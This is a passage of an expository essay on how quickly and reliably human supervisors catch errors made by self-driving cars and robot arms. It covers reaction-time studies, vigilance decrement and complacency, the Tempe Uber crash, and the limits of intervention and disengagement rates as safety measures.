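Later estimates from the same source are similar. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, list averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds and note that the reports for 2015 to 2017 included reaction times. However, the average depends on which companies are included. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose individual means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

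All of these figures depend on California's definition of reaction time, which runs from when the test driver "was alerted of the technology failure" to when the driver has assumed manual control. This includes the time needed to perceive the alarm, but not the time needed to see that the car is doing something wrong. If the software mistakes a lorry for open sky and raises no alarm, the reaction time can't be measured. If an alarm does sound, the measurement would still exclude any seconds before it in which the car was already in trouble.

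The Californian average therefore covers the simple task of noticing an alarm and the movement of the hands or feet, with little left to decide because the alarm already signals that the driver should take over. It doesn't measure the share of silent errors that drivers noticed. Even for errors that did raise an alarm, judging whether drivers reacted in time would require knowing how much time they had left.

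Crash reports include takeovers that did not prevent a collision. Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. A disengagement occurred in 24% of them, and in 68% of those cases the next event was the collision. Some of these drivers presumably reacted too late, but others may have been unable to avoid the crash, since the most common kind was a rear-end collision. The 68% can't be used to calculate how often takeovers prevent crashes, because the sample leaves out every takeover that did.

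### Why drivers in simulators take longer

In driving simulators, people take about three times as long. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Timing usually started with a request to take over or a critical event on the road, and stopped when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

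The gap between these figures and the Californian ones seems to depend more on what people were doing before the takeover than on the use of a simulator. Liang and colleagues treat the gap as a sign that simulators and real cars give different results. However, Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of how realistic the simulator was, and studies in their most realistic category, which includes five with real cars, still averaged 2.57 seconds.

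Many participants in these studies were reading, watching videos or using a phone, which a safety driver is not supposed to do. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average in studies that compared people with and without one, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29 seconds. Participants also had their hands off the wheel, because Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required at least one hand on it.

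Practice also helps, with people reacting a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Many experiments measure the first few takeovers a person has ever made, whereas Google's drivers had completed formal training and had instructions to take control whenever they felt it necessary.

Reaction times differ partly because people choose how long to take. When an experiment gave people more time before a collision or another limit, they took 1.35 seconds longer on average. The longest time, 19.79 seconds, comes from a study in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown. People who had to brake as soon as a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds, close to the Californian average. People can therefore react faster than the mean of 2.72 seconds, and a supervisor who sees a collision coming may well do so.

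Alarms also speed up takeovers, though two meta-analyses disagree about how much. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request shortened the response by 0.58 seconds on average. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis combined 51 studies and found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times. Both results suggest that supervisors who have to notice errors by themselves will respond more slowly. Even the experiments without an alarm contained an obvious event to react to, such as a stationary car in the lane.

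A quick takeover is not always a good one. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, more weaving within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Urgent situations may cause both the quick takeovers and the crashes, so this doesn't prove that hurrying is harmful. But it does show that taking the wheel doesn't by itself prevent an accident.

Liang and colleagues add a buffer to the takeover time. They compared the warning times that various studies recommended with how long drivers took to take over. Drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warnings were six seconds longer. The buffer gives slow drivers more time to take control and leaves time to steer or brake afterwards. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

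### Stopping an industrial arm

Industrial safety researchers timed people's reactions to robot arms long before learned policies existed. To program an arm, a worker often stands within its reach and moves it step by step with a hand-held control box. If the arm moves unexpectedly, the worker has to stop it before it hits them.

Helander and colleagues asked nine men to watch an arm move back and forth along a straight line and to hit an emergency button if it went past its usual end point. The arm overshot in three of the 20 to 30 movements in each trial. The researchers tested four speeds and reported reaction times for three.

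| Arm speed | Reaction time | Distance past the end point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

People reacted faster to the faster arm, probably because its overrun was easier to see, so tripling the speed increased the overrun by only about 80%. Relying on this result elsewhere would be unwise because the participants had practised, knew which error to expect, and could see exactly where the arm should have stopped. An operator watching a learned policy put away dishes can't see exactly where the arm should stop.

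In an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in Japan, participants pressed a button to raise a robot arm, and the arm moved towards them instead. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, report that the eleven participants took 0.53 seconds on average to release the button. To allow for slow reactions, Sugimoto's group added two standard deviations, which gave 1.42 seconds. At 14 cm per second, the arm moves 19.8 cm in that time, slightly less than the 20 to 30 cm that the group assumed would separate it from a worker's face. Japan's safety guidance recommended 14 cm per second as the automatic speed limit for teaching.

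The American and international standards set the limit at 25 cm per second (250 mm/s). At that speed, the arm would move 35.5 cm in 1.42 seconds and could hit the worker. Helander and Karwan call the limit "clearly arbitrary" and add that members of the standards committees recognised this. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, proposed about 15 cm per second at the time, based on industry experience and foreign recommendations. A3, a robotics trade association, reports in *News About Changes in Robot Standards* that the later international standard renamed "slow speed" to "reduced speed" and kept the 250 mm/s limit.

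Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion*, tested conditions closer to real work. Five students and four industrial workers did another task while monitoring the arm. The arm moved further before they responded when it was faster, when the other task was more demanding, when the light was dim, and when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a speed limit of 17 cm per second for arms without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the robot when the person lets go.

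Most of the extra delay in such conditions presumably comes from noticing the problem, since the hand has the same distance to travel in dim light. The Californian timing mostly leaves out this stage.

### Noticing that a robot has gone wrong

People lag behind a robot's movement even when they know it is coming. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), 13 people watched a simulated humanoid robot bend and straighten its arm. They had to flex their wrist when the robot's elbow bent and relax it when the elbow straightened, while an armband measured their muscle activity. Their response came about 20 time steps late, which the paper reports as 0.66 seconds, although at the stated 30 milliseconds per step it would be 0.6. The robot repeated the same movement throughout, and nobody had to judge whether it was a mistake,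 so the figure is a rough guide to how far a person's signal trails a robot's movement, not to how fast people notice errors.

Reactions can be even slower in actual supervision. Liu and colleagues' operator needed two seconds on average, more than twice the Californian figure. This is plausible because the operator had to recognise the arm's mistakes without an alarm and may have waited to see whether it would recover.

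Other researchers look in people's faces for the first signs that they have noticed an error. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) describes a case study in which five people watched a robot make mistakes. On average, their faces reacted 0.02 seconds before what the researchers marked as the start of the visible error, with a standard deviation of 2.21 seconds. Some participants evidently anticipated the mistake. For errors the researchers call conceptual, the average reaction came before the marked start.

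The standard deviation shows that people did not always notice errors instantly, even though the average reaction time was about zero. If the times were roughly normally distributed, nearly one reaction in five would have come more than two seconds after the marked start of the error. Five people are far too few to estimate this share reliably. The result also depends on when the error "started", which is much harder to define for a robot that is gradually going wrong than for an alarm. A takeover would also take longer than a frown, since the person still has to decide and move.

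*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) uses people's reactions to detect a robot's errors. It measures the delay from when the robot's movement and grip show an error to when the system detects it through the person's speech, face or explicit report. Starting from the error is better than starting from an alarm, because the delay then includes the time the person takes to notice the error.

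The study's other measure, the percentage of errors detected, counts only the errors that participants said they had observed and gives the share of these that the system then detected. It doesn't measure the share of the robot's errors that people noticed, because it leaves out errors that nobody saw and the researchers excluded participants who reported no errors. Estimating that share would require including these participants and comparing all the reports with a full list of the robot's errors.

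### What fits into a reaction time

The following figures are only illustrative. They show what happens before the supervisor has control if the reaction time is 0.83 seconds, the Californian average, or two seconds, as for the operator in Liu and colleagues' study.

| Machine | In 0.83 seconds | In 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm at 0.5 m/s | moves about 0.4 m | moves 1 m |
| Car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) | travels about 12 m | travels 30 m |
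| Controller running at 50 Hz | issues about 41 commands | issues 100 commands |

An arm that can move a metre before anyone stops it can reach most objects on a table. Whether this matters depends on the error. Suppose the arm has picked up the salt instead of the sugar and is carrying it to a cup a metre away at 25 cm per second. The supervisor has four seconds to stop it, so a two-second reaction is fast enough. But the error is hard to notice, because the arm moves smoothly and only the label on the jar shows the mistake.

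A cup that slips out of the gripper 20 cm above the table lands after 0.2 seconds. A gripper that swerves at half a metre per second towards a glass 10 cm away hits it in the same time. Both accidents take less time than the fastest average reaction in the emergency-button experiment, where people knew which error to expect. A supervisor can prevent such accidents only by reacting to an earlier sign, such as a cup that sits crookedly in the gripper.

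The mix of errors can therefore matter more than the supervisor's reaction time. Take 100 harmful errors, of which 60 are slow and 40 are fast, with these invented percentages:

| Type of error | Errors | Noticed | Noticed errors with enough time | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object carried away | 60 | 90% | 95% | 51 |
| Slip or strike | 40 | 90% | 5% | 2 |

The supervisor notices 90 of the 100 errors but catches only 53. Reacting a little faster to the slow errors would add at most three catches. If the robot were changed so that half of the noticed fast errors left enough time to react, the supervisor would catch about 69.

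### Taking over in the middle of a chunk

A policy that plans in action chunks has already decided on its next movements when the supervisor steps in. On the robot that Hu and colleagues built, pressing the button replaces the policy's commands immediately, even partway through a chunk. If the software checked for a takeover only between chunks, the supervisor would wait up to half a second with that robot's half-second chunks, and a quarter of a second on average. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel another 25 cm in half a second.

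An experiment with eggs shows how much a short delay can matter. Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018), in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, moved a robot arm towards an egg and asked four people to press a button to stop it as close to the egg as possible without touching it. A learning program had to carry out the stop. One version of the program finished updating what it had learned before it acted on the button press, while the other acted first and updated afterwards. The researchers added 50 milliseconds to each update to imitate a program with more to compute.

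Over 80 attempts with each version, the one that made the stop command wait had more than four times as many failures as the one that acted on it first, which failed about as often as a hard-wired stop. The same people used both versions and didn't know which was running. A delay of this size matters most when someone leaves no margin, as these participants tried to do and as a supervisor does by reacting at the last moment.

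Being able to interrupt a chunk doesn't help with noticing, though, since a bad chunk can look as smooth as a good one.

### Buying time with lower speed and force

If the arm must travel a distance d before it does harm, the time available is d/v, where v is the arm's speed. Halving the speed doubles the time, and the arm usually also stops sooner. At 0.5 m/s, an arm 40 cm from a glass reaches it in 0.8 seconds, so a supervisor who reacts in 0.83 seconds, as a driver might, is too slow. At 0.25 m/s, the supervisor has 1.6 seconds.

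Lowering a robot's top speed need not add much time to a task. In *Tortoise and the Hare Robot*, Rea, Rahmani and colleagues (2017) had people steer a robot remotely through an obstacle course with different speed settings. Lower top speeds led to fewer collisions and a lower workload, and the runs took only slightly longer. The participants were driving the whole time, so the study doesn't show how much a speed limit would help someone who mostly watches.

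People may also respond to a slow robot by leaving themselves less room. In another Japanese experiment, which Helander and Karwan describe, Nagamachi asked people to stand as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm per second, but only 1.3 cm when it moved at 14 cm per second. The slower arm would cover its distance in less than a tenth of a second, while the faster arm would take about four tenths. Helander and Karwan caution that students in a laboratory may have felt safer than workers would. A supervisor could make a similar mistake by letting a slow arm get very close to a glass before stepping in.

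A force limit works differently because it can give the supervisor time to act after contact. Suppose the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, as in CR-DAgger, and presses on a glass that breaks at 40 newtons. If the arm's planned path continues into the glass at 5 cm per second, the force grows by 50 newtons per second and the glass breaks after 0.8 seconds. At 50 cm per second, it breaks after only 0.08 seconds, even without counting the initial impact. If the controller keeps the force at or below 30 newtons, slow pressing won't break the glass, and the supervisor can take as long as they like to move the arm away.

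A force limit, like the one in HIL-SERL, can't protect against errors whose harm doesn't depend on force, such as pouring salt into someone's coffee. It also doesn't help with a dropped cup, which takes the same 0.2 seconds to fall however gently the arm was holding it.

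## Watching for rare errors over long periods

Reacting quickly only helps if the supervisor notices the error, and two well-studied effects make people miss more errors. In the vigilance decrement, people detect a smaller share of rare events the longer they watch. In automation complacency, people check a system less because it has worked reliably. Either effect can occur without the other. A supervisor can be complacent from the start of a shift, and one who distrusts the robot can still miss more errors after an hour of watching.

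Both effects mainly lower the share of errors that the supervisor notices. The catch rate falls in proportion, even if the supervisor reacts just as quickly as before to the errors they notice.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch, despite their training and motivation. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes Mackworth's test, in which people watched a pointer move around a plain white surface one step per second and reported the rare times it skipped a step. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour, so a skip came roughly every two minutes.

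Over a two-hour session, detection dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research, puts the initial drop at about 10%, followed by a slower decline. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

A modest drop in detection can add a lot of misses if people started out well. One of the curves in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of vigilance research, falls from about 85% detection to about 75%, so the share of missed events rises by two thirds, from about 15% to about 25%.

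Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more errors the longer they watch. People may become worse at telling an error from normal operation, they may want stronger evidence before they report one, or they may stop looking. False reports often become rarer over a session too, which suggests that people grow more reluctant to report. But people who have stopped looking don't make false reports either, so it is hard to tell from the number of reports alone whether people are reluctant or not looking.

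Performance on some watching tasks declines little or not at all. In experiments with six to 36 displays, any of which could show a signal, people performed almost as well after several hours as at the start, although they missed many signals throughout. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cites an early critic who had never found the usual decline in close simulations of radar search. A robot at work is more varied than a clock face, so Mackworth's figures may not apply to it directly.

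### Checking less because the system works

The founding experiments on complacency used a simple flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

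After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So they could see the failures, but missed them when other work competed for their attention.

This comparison is between steady and changing reliability, and some people in the steady group had a routine that was consistently poor. It therefore shows that people check less when a system is predictable, which isn't quite the same as checking less because the system is good.

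Experience doesn't seem to prevent complacency. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, finds it in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice can't overcome it.

### Supervising automated cars

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the decrement also occurs in a simulated automated car, where the driver has to spot rare hazards that the car may miss. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and tended to react more slowly as the drive went on. In a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to respond to such hazards fell by up to 21% after 40 minutes (Auto Dealer Today, *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time*, 2019).

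*Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, found that time on the road had no significant overall effect on how fast people responded to hazards. Responses slowed slightly during partially automated driving but stayed about the same during manual driving. These results concern response speed, so they don't contradict the fall in detection that Greenlee and colleagues measured.

Other measurements suggest that the slowing is small. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes two studies in which people took a five-minute reaction test after each drive. Without music, they reacted 16 milliseconds more slowly after supervising a self-driving car than after driving in one study, and 22 milliseconds more slowly in the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and the first study had only nine people in this comparison. A car at 15 m/s travels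 33 cm in 22 milliseconds, far less than it travels while nobody notices a hazard. However, the slower reactions may be a sign of sleepiness that also makes people miss hazards.

Most research on driver vigilance under partial automation comes from short simulated drives. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) lists 20 papers on the subject. Only two used real roads, and no drive lasted more than an hour. In fourteen, drivers faced critical events, such as an obstacle the car failed to detect, and nine of those used a single event. With one event, researchers can compare people after short and long drives, but they can't follow how one person's detection changes.

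Real errors can also be much rarer than laboratory ones. McWilliams and Ward cite an on-road analysis of an automated car that needed its driver once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 miles per hour, that is once every two and a half to four hours, compared with about every two minutes in the clock test.

The robot-arm experiments in the earlier sections mostly measured how well the policy learned, so they provide little evidence of whether the supervisor's attention faded. Some involved enough supervision for fading attention to matter, since HIL-SERL needed six hours of training to learn to fit a timing belt. Takeovers normally become rarer during such training because the policy improves, but a supervisor who was paying less attention would also take over less often. However, arms that are still learning make frequent mistakes, which should make them easier to supervise than a car that rarely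 errs.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

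| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down, and looks up at about 1 second |
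| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Starts to steer |

The system had tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers relied on the operator to handle emergencies because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

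The operator began to steer about a second after she looked up, a normal reaction time close to the Californian average of 0.83 seconds after an alarm. But she looked up too late. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. From 44 miles per hour it would need about 21 metres to stop, so full braking had to begin roughly 1.1 seconds before the point of impact. By the time she looked up, even an instant reaction could only have reduced the speed of the collision.

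How long an attentive operator would have had to react depends on when the pedestrian became visible. She appears in the dashboard video two seconds before impact, which would leave 0.9 seconds to react before it was too late for a full stop. That is barely more than the Californian average reaction time. But investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably further than the video suggests. If the pedestrian was visible when the radar first detected her, the operator would have had 4.5 seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

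According to the gaze data, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier.

That long glance came only about 15 minutes into the drive on public roads, so it is hard to blame everything on a gradual decline. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible, although we can't tell from a single case how she would have behaved in a less reliable car. She did respond to an alarm about 19 minutes before the crash, taking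 control three seconds after the system announced a disengagement.

### Does a better robot make a worse supervisor?

A robot that makes fewer errors gives its supervisor less to detect, less practice at taking over, and more reason to trust it. The supervisor may therefore be less likely to notice the next error. Some parts of this argument have much better support than others.

Across many experiments, people detect signals more accurately and quickly when signals are frequent, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In a laboratory search task similar to X-ray baggage screening, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when fewer than one in a hundred did. The model by Helander and colleagues implies that it is rational to demand stronger evidence of an error as errors become rarer.

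Practice seems to matter more for taking over than for noticing errors. The drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review were faster at their second takeover, so a supervisor who rarely takes over may well be slower. But if simple practice doesn't prevent complacency, a lack of practice can't be the main reason people stop checking.

The evidence about trust is harder to interpret. Dixit and colleagues found that when Californian test cars had fewer automatic disengagements per mile, their drivers also took over by choice less often (correlation 0.73). They attribute both this and a slight rise in reaction times with mileage to trust. But a better car would produce the same correlation even if its drivers' trust never changed, because it gives them fewer reasons to take over. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024), summarizing later studies, reports that automatic disengagements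 fell with experience while driver-initiated ones remained frequent. This suggests that the drivers had not stopped checking, although it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

The argument is therefore probably right that supervisors miss a larger share of errors as a robot improves. But the improvement can still reduce total harm, which depends on

harmful errors that get through = harmful errors × (1 − catch rate)

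In the baggage task, 1,000 images would contain 500 targets at the highest frequency, and people would miss 35 of them. At the middle frequency, they would miss 16 of 100. At the lowest, there would be fewer than ten targets, and people would miss fewer than three. People were more than four times as likely to miss a given target at the lowest frequency as at the highest, but they would miss far fewer targets in total.

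A robot that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if its supervisor becomes less attentive, though this needn't always happen. Suppose a robot makes 100 harmful errors a month and the supervisor catches 90, so ten get through. A new policy halves the errors to 50, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 70% of them, so 15 get through. If the new policy made only ten errors, no more than ten could get through, even if the supervisor caught none.

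Total harm can't rise if the number of errors falls by a factor of at least 1/(1 − c), where c is the old catch rate. This factor is ten for a supervisor who catches 90% of errors and two for one who catches half. The danger is therefore greatest when a very good supervisor watches a robot that has become somewhat better. The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than before and that the robot does the same amount of work. If a company cuts the error rate to a tenth but runs ten times as many robots, it has as many errors as it started with.

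### Remedies for inattention

There is good experimental evidence that breaks help. Shalev reports that in Mackworth's test, people who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour recovered completely. Since most of the decline occurs within half an hour, cutting a shift from eight hours to four would do little unless the supervisor also had regular breaks. Brief interruptions may be enough. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses.

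Telling people to concentrate seems less useful. Mackworth told some participants to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. A telephone message encouraging people to try harder did improve their performance sharply, perhaps because the call interrupted the monotony. Breaks might not have helped in Tempe, where the longest glance away from the road came after about a quarter of an hour.

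A second person could notice errors that the first one misses. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one five months before the crash and returned to two afterwards, according to Streetsblog USA, but this doesn't show how well two-person crews work. If each person notices 60% of errors independently, together they notice 84%. But both may get bored at the same time, or each may rely on the other. If the second person notices only a quarter of what the first one misses, the total is 70%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that automation bias, the related tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, can affect teams as well as individuals.

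Gaze monitoring directly addresses what happened in Tempe. A device that beeped after two seconds of looking down would have sounded four seconds before the impact, almost three seconds before the last chance to brake to a full stop. Some evidence also suggests that looking back at the road is enough. In an experiment in a stationary car, people did a visual task and then saw a projected road scene, and the length of the task didn't affect how well or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. However, a gaze monitor can't detect that someone is looking at the road while thinking about something else. McWilliams and Ward note that drivers report more mind-wandering after partially automated driving than after manual driving.

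Another approach is to add an automatic check that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The car in Tempe came with Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars would probably interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving 1.4 seconds to start braking and still stop in time. Its automatic braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's systems available during automated driving.

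The remaining remedy is to plant test errors so that errors are no longer rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better when they are frequent, and that people who first practise with frequent signals continue to do better when the signals become rare. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues also suggests that people check more when a system's reliability varies. One drawback is that supervisors may make more unnecessary takeovers. In a 1969 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* reviews, more frequent targets led to more correct detections but also more false alarms.

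A developer who plants errors knows how many there were, and so can estimate the share that supervisors notice, which a takeover log can't show. If a supervisor notices 30 out of 40, the estimate is 75%, with a confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if the supervisor learns to recognise them. Planted errors also have to be harmless when the supervisor misses them. Software could let an arm drift towards a glass and stop it just before contact, but making the gripper drop a cup would be unsuitable because software can't stop the fall.

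## What an intervention rate measures

An intervention rate can fall because the robot is getting better or because its supervisor is reacting to fewer of its errors. Developers often cite a falling rate as a sign of improvement, but a takeover log looks much the same in both cases. To estimate the share of errors a supervisor catches, researchers have to work out what would have happened without each takeover, and what went wrong while nobody took over. The most thorough public attempt comes from the self-driving car company Waymo. Judging by its figures, safety drivers in Arizona prevented about 59% of the contacts with other road users that its cars would otherwise have had in 2019.

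### Three rates from one log

Suppose a robot arm works ten hours a week. In the first week it completes 100 tasks, and the supervisor takes over 20 times for 30 seconds each. In the second week a faster policy completes 200 tasks, and the supervisor takes over 30 times for 10 seconds each.

| Intervention rate | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per hour | 2 | 3 | up 50% |
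| Takeovers per completed task | 0.20 | 0.15 | down 25% |
| Share of time under human control | 1.7% | 0.8% | down 50% |

All three rates are correct, but someone could make the new policy look better by quoting only the share of time, or worse by quoting only takeovers per hour.

The share of time under human control, which fell during training with TIDE, measures the human's workload. It gives almost no weight to a half-second takeover that keeps a glass from breaking. Takeovers per task is more useful for estimating how many tasks the robot can finish alone, but it depends on how the developer counts failed runs. If the arm breaks a mug and the developer leaves that run out, the rate may improve.

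The usual rate for cars is takeovers per mile, which depends heavily on where the car drives. A car on an empty motorway can cover 60 miles in an hour with hardly anything to react to. In a city centre, the same distance might take five hours and bring the car near hundreds of pedestrians.

### What the count leaves out

Whichever rate a developer chooses, the number of takeovers in it has the same three parts:

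recorded takeovers = catch rate × harmful errors + unneeded takeovers + late takeovers

A takeover is unneeded if no harm would have followed without it. A late takeover doesn't prevent the harm from the robot's error, so the error counts as missed even though the log contains a takeover.

Suppose a robot makes 100 harmful errors in a month. The supervisor catches 90 of them and takes over another 30 times without need. Some months later the robot again makes 100 harmful errors, but the supervisor has come to trust it. This time the supervisor catches only 60 and takes over another 10 times without need. No takeovers are late in either month.

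| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 100 | 100 |
| Caught | 90 | 60 |
| Unneeded takeovers | 30 | 10 |
| Recorded takeovers | 120 | 70 |
| Missed errors | 10 | 40 |

Takeovers fell by about 42%, to 70, while missed errors quadrupled to 40, and the robot did not improve. If the supervisor had taken over in 15 of those 40 cases, but too late to prevent the harm, the log would show 85 takeovers and the harm would be the same.

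Robots of very different quality can also produce the same log. Each of these would give 70 takeovers:

| Harmful errors | Catch rate | Unneeded takeovers | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 22 | 2 |
| 100 | 60% | 10 | 40 |
| 200 | 30% | 10 | 140 |

More elaborate statistics don't remove the problem. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fit curves to the disengagements of four companies testing cars in California. Their curve λ₀(t) is the expected number of disengagements per thousand miles at time t, and they treat a lower value as a sign of a more reliable system. One reason for using disengagements is that responsibility for a collision can be hard to determine. But if late takeovers are rare,

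λ₀(t) = c(t) · h(t) + u(t)

where c is the catch rate, h the number of harmful errors per thousand miles and u the number of unneeded takeovers per thousand miles. A falling λ₀ shows that the car makes fewer harmful errors only if c and u stay roughly constant, and disengagement reports contain nothing that would let anyone check this.

### California's disengagement reports

California required companies with a testing permit to report their disengagements every year from 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the car's technology failed or where safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For each disengagement, companies had to describe the cause in plain language, give the type of road, and state whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. They also had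 to report how many miles each car drove each month, but they didn't have to report errors that the driver had missed.

Companies had to decide for themselves when safety "required" a takeover, and Apple's reports show how much that decision could change the reported rate. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles between April 2017 and June 2018, with 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software, or about three per mile in total. In July 2018 Apple began to report only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. It listed 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The reported distance between disengagements grew more than 6,000-fold, probably almost entirely because Apple changed what it counted.

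Fortune (2021) reports that Apple had one disengagement every 118 miles in 2019 and one every 145 miles in 2020, and concludes that the technology seems to have improved between those two years. Perhaps it did, but 118 miles is about a seventeenth of the earlier 2,005 miles, so Apple had probably changed its criteria or its testing again.

The last annual reports under this system cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures for three developers of driverless vehicles:

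| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, uses the table to argue that Nuro isn't ready to carry passengers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns against this kind of ranking in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also exclude all miles driven under a deployment permit, which covers cars past the testing stage. For driverless services, the nearest equivalent would be how often remote staff help the cars. Companies have refused to disclose this figure.

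### Better cars or more trusting drivers

Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. In *An update on Waymo disengagements in California*, Waymo (2019) reported that its rate had halved in a year, from one disengagement every 5,595 miles to one every 11,017, and took this as evidence that its cars were handling varied situations better. A higher rate isn't necessarily a bad sign, though. Waymo added that disengagements in new territory are "actually a good thing" because each one uncovers a problem to solve.

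A change in the drivers could produce a drop of that size. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha, 2025) cites an analysis in which test drivers started more than 80% of disengagements, so most entries depend on a person's judgement. If drivers trust the car more after each uneventful week, as research on complacency would suggest, they will make fewer unneeded takeovers but also catch fewer errors, as in the example with the 100 errors. The paper also cites a review of California's data up to 2019 by Sinha and co-authors, who concluded that fewer disengagements need not mean better technology.

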